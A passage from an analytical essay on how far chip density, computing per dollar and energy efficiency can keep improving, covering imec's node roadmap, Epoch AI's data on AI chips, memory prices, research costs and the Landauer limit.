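The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can take in, and k depends on the rest of the process. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The standard model has an NA of 0.33 and prints features down to 13 nanometres, which implies a k of about 0.32. High-NA EUV raises the aperture to 0.55 and, with the same k, prints features down to 8 nanometres. To print such fine detail on the older machines, manufacturers must expose a layer more than once, which takes longer and causes more defects.

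Intel plans to use High-NA machines for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028, but TSMC has no plans to use them through 2029. Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said that the machines were "very, very expensive" and that his engineers kept finding ways to do without them. Research at imec and ASML's joint laboratory indicates that High-NA can support the node after A14. So TSMC could print finer patterns than it does, but for now it prefers to get its gains in other ways.

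### imec's roadmap to 2038

imec has the most detailed public plan for the years after 2029. TSMC, Intel, Samsung and ASML all develop future technology with imec, so its roadmap reflects what the industry is preparing for. But imec also makes its money from this research, which gives it an incentive to expect transistors to keep shrinking.

Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the gate pitch and standard cell height for each node. Standard cells are ready-made logic gates of uniform height that designers assemble into a chip. The gate pitch largely determines a cell's width, so multiplying it by the height gives a rough measure of the area a cell needs. The last two columns of the table show this measure for each node.

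| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Footprint | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 3.25 |

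This is a calculation from the roadmap, and imec itself doesn't promise a 3.25-fold gain in density. The result for A14 does agree closely with TSMC's own 23%. A 3.25-fold gain in 13 years works out at:

Doubling time = 13 × ln 2 / ln 3.25 = 7.6 years

Density would then grow by about 9.5% a year, a severe slowdown. If that rate somehow continued until 2060, chips would be about 22 times as dense as in 2026, whereas doubling every two years would make them about 130,000 times as dense.

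Little of the gain comes from putting gates closer together. The gate pitch falls from 48 to 39 nanometres, a factor of 1.23, and doesn't change between A10 and A5. The remaining factor of 2.64 comes from shorter cells. Engineers measure a cell's height in tracks, the number of metal wires that fit across it, and imec wants to go from six tracks at N2 to three at A3. It expects to need CFETs for this, probably from A7 onwards. The wires also have to get finer, and A3 may require another generation of EUV machines, with a numerical aperture of 0.75.

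In the roadmap, transistor density grows until 2028 at a rate that would double it in about ten years. From 2028 to 2038, the doubling time falls to about seven years. The speedup in the 2030s depends on a kind of transistor that nobody can yet manufacture in quantity.

A real chip will probably gain less than 3.25-fold, because the footprint isn't all that determines its area. Cells for different functions span different numbers of gates, and when cells have fewer tracks, designers may need to widen some of them or leave gaps between them to fit the wiring. SRAM and analog circuits don't scale with the footprint at all. The starting point is also somewhat idealised. Even the dense cells in Intel's 18A, its rival to N2, measure 50 by 160 nanometres, about a quarter more area than imec assumes.

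On the other hand, the footprint doesn't count the extra layers of circuitry that manufacturers might stack on a chip. imec's CMOS 2.0 proposal would split a chip into layers and use the most advanced node only for the dense logic that benefits from it. Stacking could fit far more transistors above each square millimetre than the table suggests. But every layer gives off heat, and heat from the inner layers has to escape through the others. The footprint also doesn't measure speed, power consumption or cost per transistor, any of which could make a denser chip not worth buying.

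### Slipped dates

imec's earlier roadmaps were more optimistic. In 2022 it expected N2 in 2024, A7 around 2030 and A2, the node after A3, in 2036, as Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* shows. Four years later, those dates are 2025, 2033 and 2041. The time from N2 to A7 has grown from six years to eight, and the time from N2 to A2 from twelve to sixteen, so both have stretched by a third. If the remaining schedule stretched by another third, density would double about every ten years, which is also the pace of TSMC's plans to 2029.

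CFETs have slipped less. imec's date for them moved from 2032 to about 2031 in the 2025 edition, according to a forum user's summary (benb, in *IMEC Roadmap to 2A on TechTechPotato*), and then to 2033. The date moved so little partly because imec now plans to introduce CFETs one node earlier than it planned in 2022. However, imec now describes CFETs as only one of several options for A7, so chipmakers can wait.

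Some planned sizes have slipped along with the dates. In 2025, imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* gave a cell height of 90 nanometres for its proposed A10 design, but the 2026 roadmap gives 98. An ASML slide included with the 2022 roadmap showed High-NA machines coming into use at the 2-nanometre generation and raising density to about 1,000 million transistors per square millimetre. That generation has arrived without High-NA machines, and SemiWiki expects a density of only about 757 million by 2034.

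The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which the engineering society IEEE publishes, has a worse record of forecasting gate pitch. One of its early white papers forecast that the pitch would keep shrinking until 2024 and level off at 24 nanometres, as Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports. N2 has a pitch of 48 nanometres, and imec doesn't expect it to fall below 39 even in 2038. The IRDS has also moved its date for wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033.

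The IRDS attributes the five-year delay to chipmakers finding easier gains elsewhere, which made shrinking the pitch less urgent. Its example is backside power, which makes cells smaller without making any part of them finer. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) supports this explanation because it already projected smaller cells through fewer fins and stacked devices. TSMC's decision not to use High-NA machines also fits, since a company with no other way forward would presumably have bought them.

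But if the easier gains had fully replaced the old ones, density would still be doubling every 2.5 years, and it isn't. The white paper also gave physical reasons for expecting the pitch to level off: channels shorter than about 12 nanometres would leak too much, and the contact would need about 11 nanometres. The actual pitch levelled off much earlier than that, which is hard to explain by choice alone.

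There seems to be a real limit on how far gate pitch can shrink. Chipmakers have found that they can still raise density by using fewer tracks per cell, but this is slower and also has a limit. They can cut a cell from six tracks to three, but they can't make many more cuts like that, because a cell needs at least a few wires to connect it to anything. After A3, most further gains in density would have to come from adding layers.

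## What a dollar of computing buys, and what each improvement costs

Transistor density is only one of the three things that determine price-performance:

Operations per second per dollar = (transistors per mm²) × (operations per second per transistor) ÷ (price per mm²)

The price here is what a buyer pays for the finished chip, including its memory, its packaging and the seller's profit. So the amount of computing a dollar buys can rise without any change in density, and can fall even as density rises. If density rises by 20% while the price per square millimetre rises by 40%, and nothing else changes, a dollar buys 14% less computing.

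### The record since 1940

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the best-known long series on the cost of computing. He converted each machine's speed into standard operations, a fixed mix of additions and multiplications, and divided by the cost of owning it. He assumed a real interest rate of 10% a year, a 10% yearly loss of value and 2,000 hours of use a year. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), he found little or no progress before 1940, after which computing per dollar grew by 55% a year until 2001, or roughly tenfold every five years.

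Growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year after 1980. During part of this slow period, Moore saw the number of components on a chip double annually, but computers did not get cheaper nearly as fast. Nordhaus priced whole computers, and chips were probably still a small part of the cost. Growth sped up after those two slow decades, which is slight evidence against the idea that a trend that has slowed stays slow.

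AI Impacts compared his figures with three other series and found a tenfold gain every four to eight years, depending on the series and the measure. Several of the series reuse the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) covers the years since then. They matched CPU prices to scores on SPEC, a standard set of tests based on real programs. For GPUs, they used theoretical speeds and prices collected by Epoch AI. They give growth rates in base-10 logarithms, which the table converts to ordinary percentages.

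| Period | Hardware | Growth per year in computing per dollar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–2001 | Whole computers | 55% | Nordhaus, via AI Impacts |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs | 57% | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 23% | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 3% | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 39% | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 21% | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 49% | Epoch AI |

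At 3% growth a year, computing per dollar takes more than twenty years to double, which is close to a plateau. But the 3% averages four tests with very different results. For integer tasks that a server can spread over many cores, a dollar bought about 12% more each year after 2015. For single tasks heavy in decimal arithmetic, the cost rose about 15% a year. Pandemic shortages probably made the figures worse, and most of the tested machines were expensive servers, so the results may not hold for laptops. Still, you'd expect this split after clock speeds stalled.

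GPU improvement slowed too, though much less, so how fast computing improved overall depends on how much of it moved to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no good data on this, so they tried several assumptions. If GPUs did 5% of the work by 2022, computing per dollar grew by about 4% a year after 2015. If they did half of it, the growth was about 21% a year.

### What the 49% measures

For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold, across 24 types, and divided it by the money spent on them. A line fitted through those twelve quarters gives growth in performance per dollar of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3.

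Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts twice as much as one on 8-bit numbers. The peak is theoretical, and real programs fall short of it by varying amounts.

Almost all of the growth came in one burst. Computing per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One successful product generation is weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives some support. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of about 49% a year. However, the P100 came just before Nvidia added circuits dedicated to AI arithmetic in 2017, so a comparison starting after that change would give a lower rate.

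### Where the gain came from

Successive Nvidia chips improved in quite different ways. In this table, performance and transistor counts come from Nvidia's published specifications, and performance per dollar comes from Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

| Step | Performance | Transistors | Performance per transistor | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 3.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
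| H100 to GB200 | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold | about the same | 1.8-fold |
| GB200 to GB300 | 1.5-fold | the same | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold |

Only the H100 gained much from smaller transistors. TSMC made it on a newer node than the A100, and its transistors are about 1.5 times as dense. The GB200 and GB300 use a refined version of the H100's node, so smaller transistors contributed almost nothing to the burst of growth after mid-2024. The next generation, Rubin, will move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to Epoch AI.

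For the GB200, Nvidia joined two chips, each about as big as the printing machines can make, in a larger package and sold them as one processor. This puts far more computing in one place, which helps AI programs because their data doesn't have to travel as far. But two chips cost about twice as much to make as one and use more power (up to 1,200 watts, against 700 for the H100), so a larger package by itself does little for price-performance.

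The GB200 was nonetheless a much better buy than the H100, because it cost only about 1.4 times as much. It contained more than twice the silicon and memory, so Nvidia probably accepted a smaller markup.

Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $52 billion in 2025. Based on its sales data, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, or 3.8 times as much. The two figures don't cover exactly the same companies, and component costs exclude design, research and testing. If competition cut prices to the cost of components, a dollar would buy 3.8 times as much computing, but that gain could happen only once. It would equal a little over three years of progress at 49% a year.

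Google's own chips give an idea of how lower margins would affect the price of computing. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Google designs the TPU itself and buys it from manufacturing partners, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. An outside customer would get less computing per dollar. Something similar has already happened in cloud computing, where Coyle and Hampton found that British prices fell fastest around the end of 2013, when new competitors arrived, and more slowly after the mid-2010s.

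Specialised design gets more work out of each transistor. A CPU has to cope with any program, so it uses many of its transistors to decide what to do next and to fetch the right data. AI consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, so designers can leave out most of that circuitry and fill the chip with multipliers. This is one reason GPUs kept improving after 2015 while CPUs nearly stopped. Specialising works only once for each task, because there isn't much left to remove when most of a chip already consists of multipliers, and programs that don't multiply grids don't benefit from those chips.

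Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, so more circuits fit on a chip, and each number takes less memory. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and for some purposes 4. Epoch AI multiplies operations by bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. The 49% therefore excludes most of the gain from lower precision.

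The GB300 is a partial exception. Nvidia made its 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster and cut back the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI doesn't. Its score rose because the measure uses each chip's fastest number format, but a program that needs 8-bit numbers runs no faster on it. Number formats can be halved at most twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1.

Density is the only one of these sources that has doubled repeatedly for decades, and it now takes about ten years to double. The others produced most of the recent progress, and each is fairly close to a limit. A 49% growth rate that depends on them could last several more years, but it would be surprising if it lasted thirty.

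Chips are also only part of the cost of computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, with the rest spent on things like buildings and power. Halving the price of the servers would therefore lower the total by only 30%. Servers that did twice as much work at the same price and on the same power would halve the cost of each operation, so in the long run energy efficiency matters as much as the price of chips. Buildings and cooling equipment may also get cheaper even if chips don't.

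### Better software

Programs can also make better use of the chips people already have. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that, now that transistors can't get much smaller, most future gains will come from "the Top", meaning software, algorithms and chip architecture.

Their best-known example is a short program that multiplies two large grids of numbers. Mytton gives the results in *Paper notes*, a summary on his blog. The original program was in Python, which is easy to write but slow to run. Translating it into C made it 47 times faster. The researchers then split the work between the processor's cores, kept the data in fast memory near the cores and used instructions that handle several numbers at once. The final version was 62,806 times faster than the original, taking less than half a second instead of seven hours.

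A factor of 62,806 is almost sixteen doublings, or about thirty years of Moore's Law. But this example is a best case, because multiplying grids of numbers is simple and repetitive. AI programs already use highly tuned routines for it, so AI companies have had this gain for years. The final version ran at about 40% of the processor's theoretical peak, so it could run at most another 2.5 times faster on that machine.

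Most software is much messier, and nobody has tuned it like this. Programmers have usually preferred to finish sooner and rely on faster hardware to make up for the waste. Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and to have diminishing returns. Mytton adds that even the best-run data centres use only about half of their capacity, and most use far less, so better scheduling could also save money. All this could make the computers of 2060 much more useful than their chips alone would suggest, but there is only so much waste to remove, so these gains would not be a new exponential trend.

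### The rising cost of transistors and memory

For decades, each new node made transistors cheaper. Some analysts think this has ended. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's N5 node and will cost about $11 on A16. The A16 figure could be anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens, and he is more confident that the cost will rise than he is about the amount. His cost model is private, and he sells the full report to investors. But Hutcheson also concluded that the cost of silicon is rising faster than density, and the slow density gains of recent nodes make that plausible.

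Computing per dollar grew by 49% a year. That is consistent with a doubling in the cost per transistor, because transistors account for very little of what AI companies pay. Epoch AI estimates that logic chips, which do the computing, make up 13% to 14% of component costs. Components are about a quarter of the price, so logic is only 3% to 4% of it. If the cost of logic doubled, the price would rise by just 3% to 4%, unless the seller also raised the markup.

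That protection won't last for decades. As competition reduces margins, manufacturing costs become a larger share of the price, and the cost per transistor matters again. It already matters for cheap phones, whose makers earn very little on each one.

Memory is a much larger expense. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM placed beside the processor. Epoch AI finds that HBM's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The two ranges overlap (42–62% and 54–73%) if every component's cost is as far off as it plausibly could be, but the rise is probably real. Spending on components grew by $30 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that.

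Memory prices have risen sharply since then. In February, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 90% to 95% in a single quarter. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, the average price reached $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, compared with 20 to 30 cents in the past. A common 16-gigabit chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%.

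IDC forecasts, as Gangwar reports, that the average phone price will rise by 28.7% in 2026 and a further 16.5% in 2027, or 50% over the two years. Part of that increase comes from cheap phones disappearing. IDC counted 533 million phones under $200 in 2025 and expects only 180 million in 2027. Buyers of the same sort of phone as before will face a smaller rise, since IDC expects brands to raise prices by 10% to 30%. IDC forecast in the spring that PCs would cost 18.3% more in 2026, and it now expects another 15.7% in 2027. No plausible improvement in their processors makes up for that, so price-performance is currently getting worse for ordinary buyers.

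These prices reflect a shortage more than the cost of making memory. Samsung earned a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, and profits like that pay for new factories. Even if the spike lasts until late 2028, as IDC expects, we can infer very little from it about the 2060s. But DRAM density now only about doubles in a decade, so manufacturers can no longer end a shortage by shrinking memory cells and have to build more factories instead.

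### Eighteen times the research effort

Even while Moore's Law held, it took more and more people to keep it going. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how many more. They treat progress as a product:

Growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats growth under Moore's Law as constant, with transistor counts doubling every two years. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing what chip companies and their suppliers spent on research by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. That number grew more than 18-fold from the early 1970s to 2014. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year.

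The research required may have increased less than 18-fold. Companies may have spent more because they were selling more chips and could afford it, even if a smaller budget would have kept density on schedule. Their budgets also covered the design of new products, and rivals often paid separately to solve the same problem. But density growth has slowed sharply since 2014 even though research budgets kept growing, which suggests that further gains are getting harder.

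A simple calculation shows what happens if research effort stops growing. There were about 21 doublings in the period, and 18 is roughly 1.15 multiplied by itself 21 times, so each doubling needed about 15% more researchers than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling takes 15% longer instead:

Years for doubling number n = 2 × 1.15ⁿ⁻¹

If each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and the first takes two years, then the second takes 2.3 years, the third 2.6 and the tenth seven. The first nine take about 34 years in total. A technology that was doubling every two years in 2026 would improve about 500-fold by 2060, compared with 131,000-fold if it kept doubling every two years. By then, its growth would have slowed to about 10% a year.

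This is too generous for density, which no longer doubles every two years. If the next doubling takes ten years and the same 15% rule applies, there is time for about three doublings by 2060, an eightfold gain. Steady ten-year doublings would give between ten- and elevenfold, so when progress is already this slow, freezing the research effort reduces the gain comparatively little. Cutting the effort would reduce it more, since half as many researchers would take twice as long over each doubling. AI could also change these figures if it did a large part of the research.

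### The cost of factories

Factory costs have also risen. Bajarin estimates that the equipment and buildings to process 50,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) cost about $16 billion for N5 and $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16, an increase of about 80% in five or six years. At the last major change of node, companies could reuse 60% to 70% of their old equipment, but nanosheets and backside power make much of it obsolete.

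Spread over five years of output, $29 billion comes to about $9,700 per wafer, roughly 80% more than the $5,300 for N5. Transistor density rose by considerably less than that, so the capital cost of each transistor went up.

Bajarin thinks AI is the first market big enough to bear such costs, and that without it the leading edge would have hit a much harder limit. The newest nodes are therefore an expensive product for those who need them, and makers of cheaper devices may stay on older nodes.

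If shrinking does stop, a chipmaker could keep using equipment that it now replaces every few years. Spread over twenty years, the same $29 billion comes to only $2,400 per wafer, plus repairs. Chips could therefore keep getting cheaper for some time after they stopped getting denser, though this saving, too, is available only once.

### Whether progress needs ever-growing spending

If each improvement in hardware takes more effort than the last, a steady pace of progress requires growing budgets, and AI spending can't keep growing at its present rate. The calculation from Bloom and colleagues' figures suggests that a constant budget would still buy progress, but less of it each year. This is somewhat less bleak than the pessimistic view that hardware will almost stop improving once spending levels off.

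Optimists have a reply based on experience curves. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described how the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalises this:

Cost = cost of the first unit × (total number produced)⁻ᵇ

With b = 0.32, each doubling of total production lowers the cost by 20%. On this view, production lowers costs because workers and engineers learn from it. The world has produced AI chips in large numbers only since about 2023, and new chip technology takes many years to get from the laboratory to the factory. Most of the benefit might therefore arrive in the 2030s, even if spending has levelled off by then.

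The lag is plausible, and nobody can rule it out yet. But even under Wright's law, costs keep falling quickly only if spending keeps growing. Suppose spending on AI chips has been growing 1.7-fold a year, the part of recent growth that better hardware doesn't explain, and the 20% rule applies to cumulative spending. While spending grows at that rate, costs fall by about 16% a year. If spending then stays flat, the cumulative total takes 2.4 years to double, then 4.9, then 9.7, then 19.4. Those four doublings take about 36 years, after which a dollar buys only 2.4 times as much computing. This is worse than the result for density with a fixed number of researchers.

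CPU data also fit poorly with a simple version of the law. Manufacturers kept producing chips in huge numbers after 2005, yet the yearly gain in computing per dollar fell from 57% to 23% and then to 3%. If experience were the main cause of progress, progress shouldn't have slowed that much.

Past data can't easily settle how much production matters. When Béla Nagy and colleagues tested rival formulas on 62 technologies in 2013, Wright's law and a plain exponential trend over time forecast costs about equally well. Production of most of these technologies had grown exponentially, so the two formulas gave nearly the same forecasts. The forecasts diverge only when production stops growing for a long time while research continues, which has never happened in the chip industry.

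## How much room physics leaves

Physics limits how much computing can be done with a joule of energy, and the limit is close enough to matter this century. Silicon chips of the present kind could probably become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. Other kinds of machine could do better, but any that erase information as they work could be at most a few million times as efficient as today's chips.

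### The heat of erasing a bit

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must give off a small amount of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found in 1961 that only operations that lose information have to. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, gives NOT and AND as examples. A NOT gate turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so you can always work out the input from the output. An AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs all produce a 0, so you can't tell from a 0 which pair went in.

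The minimum heat follows in four steps:

1. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible starting states end up as one.
2. The laws of motion never merge two states of the world into one. If you knew exactly what every particle was doing, you could run the motion backwards and recover the bit. So the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must still exist somewhere, and if it isn't in the computer's memory, it is in the random jostling of atoms and electrons.
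3. Those particles now have twice as many possible arrangements as before. Their entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of possible arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Doubling W adds k ln 2.
4. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes heat equal to T times k ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this gives:

Heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

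The Landauer limit is the minimum energy that must be lost as heat when a bit of information is erased. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) dates its experimental confirmation to 2012. In a chip, electrons go from known paths to unknown ones, and their energy escapes as heat (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Reversible computing erases nothing, so in principle it avoids the limit.

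According to Physics World, the energy of one switching event has fallen roughly a millionfold, from nanojoules in old stand-alone transistors to femtojoules in modern chips. A femtojoule is still about 350,000 times the Landauer limit.

### Why reliable switches need more

You couldn't build a useful computer from ordinary switches that ran at the Landauer limit, because heat also flips bits by accident. A transistor keeps its bit behind an energy barrier, and now and then the jostling of atoms supplies enough energy to cross it. If the barrier has height E, the chance of an error is roughly:

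Chance of error = e^(−E/kT)

With a barrier of kT ln 2, the chance is exactly one half, so the bit is no better than a coin toss.

An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs through 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, that makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. At an error rate of one in 10¹⁸, the chip would make about 15 errors every second. Even that rate requires an energy barrier of 41 kT, 60 times the Landauer limit. Reducing errors to one a year would require a barrier about 89 times the limit.

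This calculation is rough, but it fits the margin of ten to a hundred times that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) allow in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Current chips turn most of the barrier's energy into heat at every switch, so the margin adds to the energy they use each time.

### What silicon chips could reach

Ho and colleagues wanted to know the most that CMOS chips could ever do with a joule. They counted operations on 4-bit numbers, because short numbers take the least energy. Their model adds the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging the wires between them:

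Energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × voltage² × wires)

They gave each quantity a range for the best chip that anyone could build:

| Quantity | Optimistic end | Pessimistic end |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
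| Average length of a wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The number of switches per operation is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in a given step, which gives the lower figure of 30. But real chips also need circuitry to control the calculation. Ho and colleagues worked out that an H100 has about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier, which gives the upper figure of 3,000 if all of them switch. A joule would power between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, counting only the energy used by the transistors.

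Wires are the harder problem. To send a signal, a chip has to charge a wire, and a longer wire needs more charge. As transistors shrank, each switch took less energy, but the capacitance of a metre of wire has hardly changed since at least 2007, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Counting only the wires, the ranges in the table give anything from about 2 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁹ operations per joule. (The published table has 1.3 × 10¹⁸ as the upper figure, but its own inputs multiply to ten times that.)

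Voltage has a large effect because the formula squares it. Cutting it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce the energy lost in wires 49-fold. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but a transistor would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saved. One group found that simple circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because leakage wastes too much below that. Another thinks that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

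Ho and colleagues left leakage out of their model because transistors with fins leak so little. Eighty billion of the older flat transistors would waste about 520 watts through leakage, most of an H100's power, while the same number with fins would waste about a hundredth of a watt. Ignoring leakage is less safe at very low voltages.

They then drew values from these ranges at random many times, treating each factor of ten as equally likely. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule.

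Comparing this ceiling with an H100 requires converting it to operations on 16-bit numbers. A simple multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so numbers four times as long take about 16 times the work. That lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², so there is room for a 207-fold improvement. At the ceiling, a chip could do the work of a 700-watt H100 on 3.4 watts, about as much power as a phone can handle.

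The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way, and Ho and colleagues summarise the room as 50 to 1,000 times. The conversion could also be off, because in practice chips usually do only twice as many operations, not four times as many, when the numbers are half as long. If the energy per operation rises in proportion to length, the room is about 840-fold.

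There is also reason to think 207 is too high. Ho and colleagues found that the average wire is about five times as long as the gate pitch. Their optimistic length of 12.5 nanometres therefore requires a gate pitch of 2.5 nanometres, but imec expects 39 nanometres in 2038. At that pitch, the average wire would be about 195 nanometres long, slightly worse than the pessimistic end of their range.

Suppose that in the model wires stay 190 nanometres long, their capacitance doesn't improve, and each operation uses 300 switches and 300 wires. Chips could then become only about 11 times as efficient as an H100 at 0.6 volts, or almost 90 times as efficient at 0.2 volts. So unless wires improve much more than anyone now plans, most of the remaining efficiency gains depend on lowering the voltage. Dennard scaling ended because engineers had difficulty doing that.

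The ceiling applies only to digital chips that store bits as electric charge, erase information as they work and keep memory separate from the processor. Ho and colleagues also exclude engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. A computer that breaks one of these conditions might do better. The human brain breaks several of them, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts it 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude ahead of current chips in operations per joule. Nobody knows how to count a brain's operations properly, so this is weak evidence, but most of that range exceeds the efficiency imec's wires would allow at 0.6 volts.

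### The distance to the Landauer limit

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, estimates how much room for improvement there is beyond silicon. The group wanted to know where feedback loops in AI progress would have to stop, and it calls the paper a rough research note.

At the Landauer limit, a joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to cover the intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It assumes that current chips do about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought's summary rounds to six. The figure for current chips is somewhat high for 8-bit numbers, but correcting it would add only about one more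 doubling.

MIT Technology Review similarly puts today's chips less than six orders of magnitude above the limit, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America.

Forethought's figure includes no margin for reliability. If each erasure needs ten to a hundred times the Landauer limit, the room for improvement falls from three-million-fold to between 30,000-fold and 300,000-fold. A machine that recovered the energy of its barriers instead of turning it into heat could get closer to the full three million, but it would need a very different design from current chips.

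### When the room would run out

A steady doubling time turns these factors into dates:

Years left = doubling time × log₂(room for improvement)

Ho and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 years, both for computers in general since 2000 and for GPUs over the 15 years before their study. At that rate, a 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings, which take about 21 years, so silicon chips would reach their ceiling around 2044, before the 2060s. A three-million-fold gain is 21.5 doublings, which take 58 years, so the Landauer limit would be reached around 2083, after the 2060s.

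This is a calculation from two separate estimates, and none of their authors forecast these dates. The estimates also use different precisions (4-bit numbers converted to 16-bit in one and 8-bit numbers in the other), so dividing one factor by the other wouldn't give a meaningful result. The table shows how much the dates depend on the pace:

| Efficiency doubles every | Growth per year | 207-fold used up | Three-million-fold used up |
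|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 2038 | 2068 |
| 2.7 years | 29% | 2044 | 2083 |
| 4 years | 19% | 2054 | 2111 |
| 6 years | 12% | 2069 | 2154 |

The energy efficiency of recent AI chips has mostly doubled faster than every 2.7 years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives growth of about 40% a year, the figure in the first row of the table. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years while power consumption doubled only about every 15 years. Together, these imply that efficiency doubled every 1.6 years.

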